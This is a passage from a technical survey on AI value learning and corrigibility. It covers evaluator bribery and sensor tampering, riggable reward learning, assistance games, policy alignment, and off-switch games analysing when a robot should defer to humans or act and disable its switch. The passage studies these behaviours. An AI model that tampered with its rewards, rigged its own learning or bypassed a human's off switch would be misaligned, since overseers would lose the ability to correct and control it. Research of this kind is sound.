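The agent that bribes the evaluator uses two incompatible models of her. When it plans, it correctly predicts that she will report positive numbers if bribed, but when it interprets those numbers, it treats them as if she had given them freely. An agent that used either model throughout would not bribe her. If it thought that the bribe had no effect on her reports, it would expect 4 from bribing and then learning, compared with 5 from learning alone. Such an agent would still be vulnerable if somebody else bribed her, because it would go to 10 on its second move whatever her utility function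 was, and would average 0 instead of 5.

### Value reinforcement learning

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* describes the same mismatch in general terms. In its model, the evaluator sees the state correctly and produces an *inner reward*, which is the state's true utility. The agent sees only an *observed reward*, which may differ because the agent has tampered with its sensors. In Cohen's construction, by contrast, the evaluator may be wrong about the state, but her reward reaches the agent intact.

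The agent has two sets of probabilities. B gives its predictions about states and observed rewards. C gives its beliefs about the utility function, which it updates as if each observed reward were the true utility of the state. The value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s),

summed over states s, rewards r and utility functions u. After the agent sees r in state s, it believes only in functions that give s the value r. The sum over u is therefore just r, and V(a) is the expected observed reward. An agent that learns in this way has no more protection against tampering than one that maximises reward directly.

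In one of the paper's examples, a chess program can reach a neutral position or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to losing being worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0 either way. The program can also make its sensor show 1 whatever happens. If it does this and loses, it takes the reading as evidence that losing is good and values the result at 1, even though losing is worth −1/3 by its original beliefs.

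The paper proposes restricting the agent to *consistency-preserving* actions, after which the rewards that the agent predicts with B have the same probabilities as the rewards that C implies. This rule excludes altering the sensor and losing, because B predicts that the altered sensor will show 1 every time, while C implies that a loss should bring a reward of 1 only a third of the time. The program therefore prefers the neutral position to losing. The paper compares the forbidden action to opening a fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes. Seeing milk in the fridge may be evidence that there is milk, but the decision to look should not be.

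For any action that passes the test, the agent's value function reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s),

which is the expected utility under the mean utility function. The designer does not have to list the actions that would count as tampering. The agent only needs to compare two sets of probabilities.

The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, so it doesn't directly apply even to the two-move number line. The paper leaves longer problems open. It also rejects the approach of maximising the current mean utility function at each step. Such an agent would expect its future selves to pursue somewhat different goals, so it would have a reason to avoid learning. Cohen's agent avoids this problem by choosing a policy for the whole horizon at the start.

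In a test with 20 states and 10 utility functions, an ordinary reward-maximising agent always chose a state with a sensor stuck at the maximum. The consistency-preserving agent worked out its prior over utility functions from two states known to have sound sensors, then chose among the actions that its consistency rule permitted. Under most settings, the rule allowed only states with sound sensors.

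The test can still allow some tampering. On the number line with an even prior, the agent expects positive and negative reports equally often. Reversing the sign of every report doesn't change this, so the reversal passes the test. Following the reversed reports then gives a true average of −5, as it did when the evaluator herself reversed the sign, although the agent still calculates an average of 5 using the functions it adopts. In the paper's experiment, the uneven prior usually prevented this kind of tampering.

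### Rigging and influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* gives separate names to what the bribe does and what the reversed reports do. It describes a *learning process* by the probability P(U | h) that it gives to each utility function U after each complete history h. A process is *uninfluenceable* if these probabilities come from learning about a fixed fact. To state this precisely, let μ be an environment, meaning a full description of how the world responds to the agent's actions, including what people would answer if asked. There must be some fixed rule P(U | μ) that links environments to utility functions, so that

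P(U | h) = Σ P(U | μ) × P(μ | h),

summed over environments. The agent's actions can affect how much it finds out about μ, but they cannot change μ itself.

A process is *unriggable* if no policy changes the average utility function that the agent expects to learn. For each policy π, this average is

Σ P(h | π) × P(U | h) × U,

summed over histories and utility functions. It must be the same for every policy, and the same must hold from any point partway through a history. Otherwise the process is *riggable*. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

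With honest reports, the number-line agent learns U₊ and U₋ with equal probability, and it cannot change these probabilities. The bribe makes it learn U₊ for certain, so the process is riggable. If the agent can interfere only by reversing the reports, it still learns each function half the time, so the process is unriggable, but the agent can influence which function it learns in each case.

The paper's main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals a fixed fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable.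 It is unriggable because the chance of each answer is one half whichever parent the child asks. It is influenceable because the parents may disagree, in which case no fixed fact about the right career could match both answers.

Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can choose to swap its goal without swapping sides. It will still be equally likely to want white or black to win, so the swap doesn't change its goal on average. But the agent will now always want its opponent to win. Losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the agent will choose the swap.

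The main theorem is that for every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average utility function after every complete history, if the set of possible environments is large enough. Enlarging the set may be necessary, but the new environments and their prior must predict the same observations as before. The set of all deterministic environments is always large enough. Since the averages are the same, each policy has the same value under both processes, so the same policies are optimal.

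An unriggable process can be harmful despite this equivalence. In the paper's matching process for parents who answer independently, if both would say "banker", the right utility function is 3/2 times the banker function minus 1/2 times the doctor function. If they would disagree, it is half of each function added together. These functions produce the correct averages, but the child had no reason to think any of them described the right career. The chess agent also has an uninfluenceable equivalent, which would likewise choose to lose.

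Cohen's agent has an uninfluenceable learning process because it treats the evaluator's utility function as a fixed unknown and updates its prior by Bayes' rule. It therefore expects no gain from pushing the evidence towards a function that is easier to satisfy. It could still use the false display on the number line, which would mislead the evaluator while giving the agent a true belief about her.

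### Losing under every candidate function

A rigging agent may accept a loss under every utility function it is considering. If the number-line agent went to 10 twice without paying the bribe, the path would be worth 20 under U₊ and −20 under U₋. Paying the bribe first lowers these values to 19 and −21. The agent still pays because the bribe changes which function is used to score the path.

The same happens with the child if the mother says "banker", the father says "doctor", and asking the mother carries a penalty of 1. Before the penalty, the banker function gives 10 and the doctor function gives 1, whatever the child does. Asking the mother scores 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father scores 1, so the child asks the mother. But asking the father is better by 1 under either fixed function, scoring 10 instead of 9 under the banker function and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor function.

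*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* calls this *sacrificing reward with certainty* and proves that the best policy for an unriggable process never does it. A riggable process does not always lead to such a sacrifice, but one can always relabel its utility functions, in a way that preserves averages, so that the best policy makes one. No such relabelling can do this to an unriggable process.

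The paper also reports results for agents trained in the grid world with the money and the stethoscope. Reaching the money is worth 10 to a banker, reaching the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each turn reduces the total by 0.1. The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks. The other agent treats the mother's answer as correct, whether or not it asks her. The last two columns show both agents' scores according to the mother's answer.

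| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Its own count | Its true score | Score of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
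| The same answer, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first two rows, the agent can already predict perfectly what each parent would say. In the first, it still walks to the mother, because the banker function counts in full only after it hears her answer. In the second, it avoids both parents and so fails to learn. As long as it does not ask, it gives the banker function a weight of one half, so the money appears to be worth 5.

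### Learning from what would have happened

The second agent in the grid world uses a general method for making a learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy, and the correct utility function is the one the agent would have learned by following that policy. In the grid world, the default is to go straight to the mother, and doing something else cannot change what she would have said.

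The paper illustrates the method with an agent that must maximise a utility function written in an envelope. If the function is the one somebody wrote an hour ago, the agent cannot influence it. If it is the one that will be in the envelope an hour from now, the agent can write its own. If it is the one the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on, the agent can still write in the envelope, but its message is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

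On the number line, the default could be to move to 5 without paying a bribe. The correct utility function is then the one the evaluator's report would have indicated after that move. A bribed report gives no information about which function that is, so the agent has no reason to pay. The agent makes the same choice as it would if it treated bribed reports as uninformative, but it now has to work out what would have happened under a policy it may not have followed.

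The method also makes it harder for people to correct the agent later. According to the paper, a learning process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to rule out rigging have to decide many details in advance, including what counts as asking a parent and who counts as a parent.

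## Working with an evaluator who chooses her reports or has the final say

So far, the evaluators, whether honest, noisy or bribed, have reported by a fixed rule. A real evaluator can predict how the agent will respond to a report and choose her report accordingly. She may also be able to stop the agent before it acts.

### An evaluator with a reason to misreport

One reader of Cohen's post pointed out that his agent picks the policy that is best according to its own prior, which may not be best according to the evaluator's. A rational evaluator would then give whatever rewards lead the agent to the policy she prefers, even if those rewards mislead it about her beliefs or utility function.

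For example, suppose the guest loves chilli. On Tuesday the host can serve either soup, worth 4, or a hot curry made with an old jar of chilli paste. The curry is worth 10 if the paste is still good and −10 if it has gone off. The host is 95% sure that the paste is good, so he gives the curry an expected utility of 9. The guest thinks the chance is only 50%, so by her beliefs the curry has an expected utility of 0. If she honestly praises the chilli in Monday's dinner, the host will make the curry. If she pretends to hate chilli, the host will make soup, and she expects to be 4 better off.

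Cohen conceded that although his agent's policy is the best response to the way it believes the evaluator gives rewards, giving rewards in that way is not her best response to the agent. He did not think this was a big problem. He wrote that a human evaluator would be wise to report her utility honestly instead of assuming that she knows something the AI doesn't.

This is good advice if the agent's beliefs are more accurate than hers. In the example, honesty leads to a better dinner on average if the paste's true chance of being good is above 70%. Pretending also does harm after Tuesday, because the host will keep avoiding chilli even after buying a fresh jar. The guest would do better to say that she distrusts the paste, but Cohen's evaluator can only send rewards.

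The conflict largely disappears if the two sides share both a payoff and a prior. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study a human who sends a robot a record of her choices, such as which of two risotto recipes she prefers. The robot estimates her utility function from the record and acts to maximise it. They show that an honest record is her best message unless her choices contain random errors, in which case a passing misjudgement can give her a reason to mislead the robot about her lasting tastes. They expect misleading the robot to be a poor strategy over repeated interactions, but leave the proof to future work. They also acknowledge that a real human and robot are unlikely to start from a prior they both know.

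### Assistance games

Cohen's agent treats the evaluator's way of reporting as given. An *assistance game* treats it as a second policy, which she chooses. The idea is also known as *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, or CIRL. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, define it as follows. A human and a robot act in a shared environment. The human knows her goal θ, and the robot has only a prior over the possible goals, which the human also knows. At each step t the human chooses an action h, and the robot sees it and chooses an action r. Both then receive the same payoff R(s, h, r; θ), which depends on the state s, the two actions and the goal. They look for the pair of policies that maximises

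J(π_H, π_R) = E[Σₜ γᵗ × R(sₜ, hₜ, rₜ; θ)],

where γ discounts later steps. Here R is what the outcome is really worth to the human, not a number she reports.

The human's actions now carry out part of the task and also give the robot evidence about the goal. How much the robot can learn from an action depends on her whole policy, because the robot has to consider what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

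A finite CIRL game with a shared payoff and a shared prior has an *equilibrium*, a pair of policies in which each is optimal given true beliefs about the other. Cohen doubted that a general CIRL game has one, but he was mistaken about these finite games. They have finitely many pairs of deterministic policies, so at least one pair has the highest expected payoff. Neither side can do better by changing its policy alone, because the payoff is shared and no other pair has a higher one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use this argument to show that their own solution is an equilibrium.

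If the two sides have different beliefs, there may be no equilibrium without randomness. Suppose the host flavours the main dish with mint or ginger, and the guest does the same with a sauce. Both care only about how much the guest enjoys the meal. The host is sure that matching flavours are worth 1 and different ones −1, while the guest is sure of the reverse. Whatever they choose, one of them will want to switch. But if each tosses a coin, neither expects to gain by doing anything else. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may randomise.

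Cohen's doubt could still be right in infinite settings. For example, if a player can name any positive whole number n and the shared payoff is 1 − 1/n, a larger number is always better, so no choice is best. Cohen's agent considers infinitely many utility functions and beliefs, so the theorem for finite games does not cover his case. Even if an equilibrium exists, the two sides may be unable to compute it.

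### What an agreed signal adds

Suppose the number-line evaluator can send one of two signals, "high" or "low", before the first of two moves. The prior is even and neither signal carries a penalty. If both sides take "high" to mean U₊, the agent knows the function from the start, so it averages 10 instead of the 5 it gets by learning from the first reward.

The evaluator and the agent need to agree on what the signals mean. It would work just as well if both took "high" to mean U₋. If only the agent reads the signals this way, it stays at 0 when it should go to 10 and goes to 10 when it should stay, for an average of −10. If it reconsiders when its first move brings a reward of −10, it averages −5.

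There is also an equilibrium in which the evaluator signals at random and the agent ignores the signals. Neither can gain by changing alone, because the agent would ignore a more informative signal and can learn nothing from a random one. They average 5 in this equilibrium, although 10 is possible, so the two sides need to settle on a good equilibrium rather than just any equilibrium.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show how a convention can emerge without prior agreement. In their example, two blocks are already stacked, and the human and the robot will each add one. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong block −1.

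Consider first a robot that assumes the human acts as if she were building alone. If she wants the wide shape, her only good move is to the side. If she wants the tall shape, the side and the top are equally good, so the robot assumes she picks each half the time. Let b be its prior probability for the wide shape. After she places a block at the side, the probability rises to

b / (b + 0.5(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

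With b = 0.2 this is only 1/3, so the robot puts its own block on top. If she starts with the top instead, the robot concludes that she wants the tall shape and puts its block at the side. So a human who wants the wide shape cannot get it from this robot, whatever she does.

If the human wants the tall shape and thinks about how the robot will interpret her, she has a reason to start by placing a block on top. This works as well as starting at the side, and it makes her goal clear. A robot that expects her to reason this way takes a block at the side as a sure sign that she wants the wide shape, and completes that shape.

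Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning produces an optimal pair of policies if it gives each goal its own set of actions and the human loses nothing by using them. The pair then does as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. In general, solving an assistance game exactly takes far too much computation, but here the computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the numbers of human and robot actions.

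The result assumes an almost perfectly rational human who expects the robot to interpret her actions this way. The following averages for b = 0.2 show what happens if she doesn't expect this.

| Human | Robot | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as if building alone | Assumes that she does | 1.6 |
| Chooses actions that show her goal | Assumes that she does | 2.0 |
| Acts as if building alone | Assumes that she is showing her goal | 1.2 |

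In the last row, a human who wants the tall shape places a block at the side half the time, and the robot takes this as a request for the wide one. Other researchers have criticised such robots for relying too heavily on assumptions about how people behave. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot responds more to the human's actions, which gives her more control over the outcome. She can get either shape, but only once she knows how the robot will interpret her actions. They tested the method by computation on this one example, without human participants.

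*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a human and an assistant who have to develop a convention over many rounds. In each round the human has a goal, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the goal, and responds. Both then receive the same payoff, between 0 and 1, which the assistant sees.

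The human's actions are like buttons, and the assistant's policy determines what each button does. If there are more goals than buttons, the human and the assistant have to choose which goals to serve well. With ten goals, ten human actions and ten responses, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies, too many to check one by one. The search is easier because adding another useful combination of button and response helps less when they already have many.

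Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both sides. Over T rounds, the algorithms guarantee at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the total payoff of the best fixed pair of policies chosen with hindsight, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). The shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero. If the two sides agree beforehand on a code that lets the human communicate a new policy through a series of actions, the shortfall grows only as about T^(1/2). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfall over 10,000 rounds is then 100 instead of 1,000.

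They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction higher than 63% unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt. This limit applies to the worst case, so a pair may do much better in an easy game. For example, the number line with a free signal has two goals and two signals, and the pair can serve both goals perfectly.

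These guarantees require the human to follow a demanding algorithm, which plans for both sides and rarely changes its plan so that the assistant can keep up. Real users won't follow it exactly. The sequence of goals must also be fixed before play begins, so the results do not cover a person whose goals change in response to what the assistant does.

### An agent with her utility function but its own beliefs

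Abram Demski's *Policy Alignment* takes up the conflict between the host and the guest from the agent's side. Suppose the agent has learned the evaluator's utility function U perfectly. A value-learning agent chooses the action a that maximises

Σₛ P_agent(s | a) × U(s).

The evaluator, however, would like it to maximise

Σₛ P_evaluator(s | a) × U(s).

Demski calls an agent that tries to approximate the second quantity *policy-aligned*. The difference matters when the agent thinks a plan will probably turn out well, the humans think it will probably turn out badly, and there is no time to find out who is right. In that case, only the value-learning agent carries out the plan. The value-learning host serves the hot curry, while the policy-aligned host serves soup, so the policy-aligned host's guest has no reason to pretend that she hates chilli.

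One commenter objected that an agent that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner would think the purchase foolish. Demski replied that if the owner considers the agent's beliefs about lotteries reliable, she will approve of a policy of buying tickets when the agent is confident. She won't want it to buy if she has good reason to think those beliefs unreliable.

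The same applies to the chilli paste. The guest can evaluate the policy "smell the paste, then make the curry if it seems good and soup if not." Suppose she thinks the host's nose is right with probability c, whether the paste is good or bad. By her beliefs the policy is worth

0.5 × [10c + 4(1 − c)] + 0.5 × [4c − 10(1 − c)] = 10c − 3.

This policy is better than always serving soup if c is above 0.7. A guest who thinks the host is right 95% of the time values the policy at 6.5 and would want the host to rely on it. Policy alignment therefore lets the agent use knowledge that the evaluator lacks, as long as she trusts how the agent acquired it.

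Demski also argues that choices alone cannot reveal beliefs and utilities separately, a result he credits to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. Someone who ignores a possibility may think it very unlikely, or may care little about what happens if it is true. A policy-aligned agent does not need to tell these apart, because it needs only the combination of belief and utility that determines what the evaluator would choose.

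The drawback is that her beliefs may be wrong. If the paste is good with probability 0.95 and the host has no way to convince her, serving soup loses 5 on average. The agent must also estimate her beliefs from its own, and it will go wrong if the estimate is poor. Demski accepts this but thinks it less serious, because an agent that knows people would strongly disagree with a plan will not carry it out, however good it thinks the plan is.

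### Letting the evaluator decide

An agent can also hand the decision to the evaluator. Its policy then responds to her decision as it would to a reward, except that it commits itself in advance to doing what she decides. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse this choice with a robot that has an off switch. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

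- act at once and bypass her, which is worth E[U];
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- defer, which means telling her what it plans to do and letting her allow it or switch the robot off.

Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U. Deferring is then worth E[π(U) × U].

If she never makes a mistake, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Compared with acting at once, deferring avoids the expected loss from cases where U is negative. Compared with switching off, it gains the expected benefit from cases where U is positive. Neither gain can be negative, so deferring is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this is exactly analogous to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

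Take an action worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. Deferring to a perfect evaluator is worth 9, because she stops the action in the one case out of ten where it does harm. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

0.9 × 10(1 − e) − 0.1 × 10e = 9 − 10e.

Deferring is better than acting only if the evaluator's error rate, e, is below 0.1. Deferring is worth 8.5 when e is 0.05 and 7 when e is 0.2. More generally, if the action is good with probability p ≥ 1/2, deferring gains 10(1 − p − e) over acting, so when the stakes are equal on both sides, the decision should go to whoever is less likely to be wrong. An agent that is 60% sure the action is good should defer to an evaluator who errs less than 40% of the time, while one that is 99% sure should defer only if she errs less than 1% of the time.

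The agent can disregard the evaluator's advice, but it must obey her if she has the final say. With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, an agent that only asks for advice acts regardless of what she says and gets 8, while one that has promised to obey her gets 7.

### How her errors and its uncertainty trade off

In practice, people tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with

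π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable human. If β is 5, she misjudges an action worth 10 or −10 about 12% of the time, so in the example the robot should act without her. If the stakes double to 20 and −20, her error rate falls to about 2%, and it should defer.

For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring over the better of the other two options is

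σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π′(U) is how quickly her chance of allowing the action rises with its utility, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. The first term is larger when there is more uncertainty and smaller when her decisions have little to do with U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

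An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but designers who make it too unsure of itself can make it less useful, because it may defer when acting would be better. Suppose the evaluator errs 20% of the time, and the designers build the robot to think that the action is good with probability 0.6 when the true figure is 0.9. The robot values acting at 2 and deferring at 4, so it defers, although acting is really worth 8 and deferring 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

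Their model also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from her decision. If the robot could get the same information elsewhere, it might disable the switch, get that information, and then decide for itself.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the normal distribution and the formula for human error. They show that five numbers are enough to determine the robot's best choice: the probability p that the action is good, its average utility g if good and d if bad, and the probabilities r₊ and r₋ that the human decides correctly in the two cases. Their proof gives the value of deferring as

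p × r₊ × g + (1 − p) × (1 − r₋) × d.

Separate error probabilities for good and bad actions matter when the stakes are unequal. Suppose a good action is worth 10 and a bad one −80, and p is still 0.9. Acting without deferring is worth 1 on average. Deferring is worth 7.2 if the evaluator is cautious and stops every bad action but also a fifth of the good ones. It is worth 5 if she is lenient and allows every good action but also half of the bad ones. Deferring to the cautious evaluator is therefore better, even though she is wrong 18% of the time and the lenient one only 5%.

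Benavoli and colleagues add this choice to their signalling game, so the robot learns about the human's utility function from her message before it decides whether to defer. If she is rational and the robot is uncertain, deferring is always optimal. If she makes random errors and the robot is certain, deferring is never optimal. If she makes errors and the robot is uncertain, whether deferring is optimal depends on the numbers, as it does above. When communicating with the robot is a burden on her, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human, because she would be making an effort to tell it something it already knows.

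Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her utility function never deferred. Three other methods, which also estimated how uncertain the robot should be, sometimes led it to defer and made broadly similar decisions. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that even a rough estimate of uncertainty is much better than none. The simulated human matched the robot's assumptions, so the experiment does not show how well the methods would work with real people.

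The off-switch game treats acting without permission and disabling the switch as the same move. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) separates them by attaching to every option an instruction on whether the robot should shut down. The robot can then block its own shutdown or cause it. A safe robot should do neither, and should otherwise carry out its task.

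### When a rational evaluator is not enough

If the agent knows something that the evaluator does not, deferring can be a mistake even if she reasons perfectly, because she has to decide without that information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that, for this reason, an agent that shares her payoff should sometimes act without asking. The agent can always defer without loss if she knows everything relevant that it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that she knows.

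Between these two extremes, giving the evaluator more information or letting her and the agent exchange a limited amount of information can make the agent defer less often under the best pair of policies. Neither change can lower the best pair's payoff. A designer who wants the agent to defer more often therefore cannot rely on making the evaluator better informed.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) questions the link between uncertainty and deference more broadly. Neth argues that an agent that is unsure of human preferences might not defer, because it might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

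The first reason is that Good's theorem assumes the agent maximises expected utility and trusts its own later beliefs. An agent that fails either condition may prefer to decide now, even if the evaluator is infallible and asking her takes no time or effort. In that case, making the agent more uncertain about her utility function gives it no reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the agent maximises expected utility, so their results do not answer this objection.

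The second reason challenges the theorem's application to people, not the theorem itself. The agent learns what the evaluator decides, which may not be what she prefers. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.75 probability that her decisions always match her preferences, and a 0.25 probability that they are no better than a coin toss. It then estimates her error rate as 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. In the example with p = 0.9, deferring is worth 7.75, so the agent acts without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this kind of error in their analysis of imperfect humans, so Neth's objection here is mainly to treating their result for rational humans as a guarantee.

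The agent and the evaluator may also disagree about her error rate. Suppose the agent puts it at 20% and she puts it at 5%. Deferring is worth 7 by the agent's estimate, so a value-learning agent acts without her. A policy-aligned agent uses her estimate, which makes deferring worth 8.5, so it defers. Demski observes that a value-learning agent can always resist people if it is confident that they are irrationally opposing a good plan. A policy-aligned agent can think the plan just as good and still give way if it believes that people would want it to on principle. It may not believe this, so Demski suggests that designers might have to build in a strong presumption in favour of accepting correction.

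## Checking the choice against other scales and decision rules

The expected utilities so far all depend on the assumption that one unit of utility matters equally under every candidate function. The evaluator's preferences alone cannot justify this assumption, and the best policy can change if it is wrong.

### Why preferences leave the scale open

Many utility functions represent the same preferences. If U ranks every gamble as the evaluator does, then so does cU + d, for any positive number c and any number d. Adding d to one candidate doesn't affect the agent's choice when it averages over candidates, because the expected utility of every policy changes by the same amount. Multiplying one candidate by c, however, can change which policy is best.

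In the two-move number-line example with an even prior, replace U₋ with kU₋. An evaluator with this function has exactly the same preferences as one with U₋. If the agent first moves to a and then follows the report, its expected utility is

0.5 × (a + 10) − 0.5 × ka = 5 + (1 − k)a/2.

If k is above 1, the best test is to move to 1, which makes the policy worth 5 + (1 − k)/2. This is 4 when k is 3 and 0 when k is 11. Testing is therefore no better than staying at 0 when k is 11, and it is worse when k is larger.

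An agent with an even prior and k = 11 makes the same choices as one that uses the original functions and gives U₊ a probability of 1/12, the threshold for testing found earlier. Expected utility multiplies each function by its probability, so only the product affects the choice. This illustrates Demski's point that choices alone cannot reveal beliefs and utilities separately. An observer could separate them here by asking the agent how likely the next reward is to be negative.

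Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, works from the axioms of decision theory to find when averaging over utility functions makes sense, and considers what this means for programs that ask people about their preferences. The questions such a program asks can also depend on the units. On the number line, learning the function before the first move is worth 5 when k is 1 and 10 when k is 11, although the evaluator's preferences are the same.

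### Using the evaluator's own numbers

In the number-line example, the evaluator's reports set the scale. After a move to 1, she reports a reward of −1 if her function is U₋ and −11 if it is 11U₋, so the agent can treat the two functions as separate hypotheses and learn which is true. In Cohen's construction, each reward is likewise the utility of some sequence of states, so nobody has to choose how to scale the candidate functions relative to each other.

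However, people use numbers differently. A polite guest may give 6 to a dreadful meal and 8 to a wonderful one, while a blunt guest who feels the same gives them 1 and 10. A host who doesn't know which kind of guest is at the table can't read the scores as amounts of utility. Limits on the scores cause another problem, because if every guest gives 10 to her favourite meal and 0 to her least favourite, the host will treat the difference between them as equally important for everyone.

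An evaluator's choices provide less information about the scale than her scores do. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model of human error, the chance that she allows an action depends only on U/β, where β measures her unreliability. Doubling both U and β leaves that chance unchanged, so no record of her decisions can show whether she cares a lot and judges poorly or cares less and judges well.

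### Equal ranges and equal variances

If the evaluator provides no unit, the agent can rescale the candidates so that their values are equally spread out. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) study this approach in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, both for comparing different people's utilities and for acting when unsure which moral theory is correct. They judge each method by whether it gives candidates with equal probability equal influence on decisions, a principle they call "equal say" and leave vague at first.

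*Range normalisation* rescales the candidate utility functions so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same under each. *Variance normalisation* instead equalises the variance, which is the average squared distance of the options' utilities from their mean. On the number line, U₊ and U₋ are mirror images, so either method sets k back to 1.

The methods can disagree if the functions have different shapes. Suppose the agent makes only one move, and the alternative to U₊ is a function V that gives states 0 to 5 a value of 0 and states 6 to 10 a value of −c. Equal ranges make c equal to 10. The variance of U₊ over the eleven states is 10 and that of V is 30c²/121, so equal variances make c about 6.35. If U₊ has a probability of 0.6, the two methods recommend different moves:

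| Method | c | Value of going to 5 | Value of going to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Equal variances | 6.35 | 3 | 3.46 |

Equal ranges favour functions like V, which put every option at one of two extremes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object to this with the example of Sophie, who can save her family from a murderer at the door by telling a lie. She is 99% sure of a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1% to a theory that forbids all lying. Equal ranges make a lie as bad under the second theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is under the first. Under equal ranges, Sophie should therefore tell the murderer the truth, even if she gave the second theory a probability of one in a hundred million.

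Another proposal rescales utility functions so that the distance from the average option to the best one is the same for each, but this gives unequal weight even to mirror images. For example, suppose one function ranks one option above ten others that are tied, and its mirror image ranks that option below the other ten by the same amount. After rescaling, the gap between that option and the rest is ten times as large in the mirror image as in the original.

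Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two formal arguments for equal variances. In the first, a function's values for n options are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Functions that value every option equally have no influence on any choice, and they form a line in this space. A function's distance from the line is proportional to the square root of its variance, so functions with equal variances are equally far from having no influence. This argument relies on the ordinary definition of distance, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede isn't obviously right here. Other definitions lead to equal ranges or equal average distances from the median option.

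The second argument concerns a slight increase in the probability of one function, starting from complete uncertainty about the others. Only under variance normalisation does the resulting change in decisions bring the same expected benefit, as measured by that function, whichever function it is. The two arguments lead them to tentatively prefer equal variances.

Any such method also needs a set of options over which to measure the spread. Using only the options currently available is simple, but it can make choices go round in a circle. Suppose the guest has one of three equally likely rankings of curry, fish and chicken:

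- curry, then fish, then chicken;
- fish, then chicken, then curry;
- chicken, then curry, then fish.

If the host chooses between two dishes, equalising the spread makes the gap between them the same under every ranking. The host therefore serves whichever dish two of the three rankings prefer, choosing curry over fish, fish over chicken, and chicken over curry. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every statistical method that uses only the available options can produce such cycles.

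They prefer to measure the spread over all the options the agent might ever face, weighted by its original probabilities of facing them. An agent will rarely know enough to do this, so they offer it as a standard for correct decisions, not a practical procedure. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes a related difficulty. Extremely unlikely histories should have little effect on the scale, but the agent cannot assign probabilities to histories until it knows how it will act.

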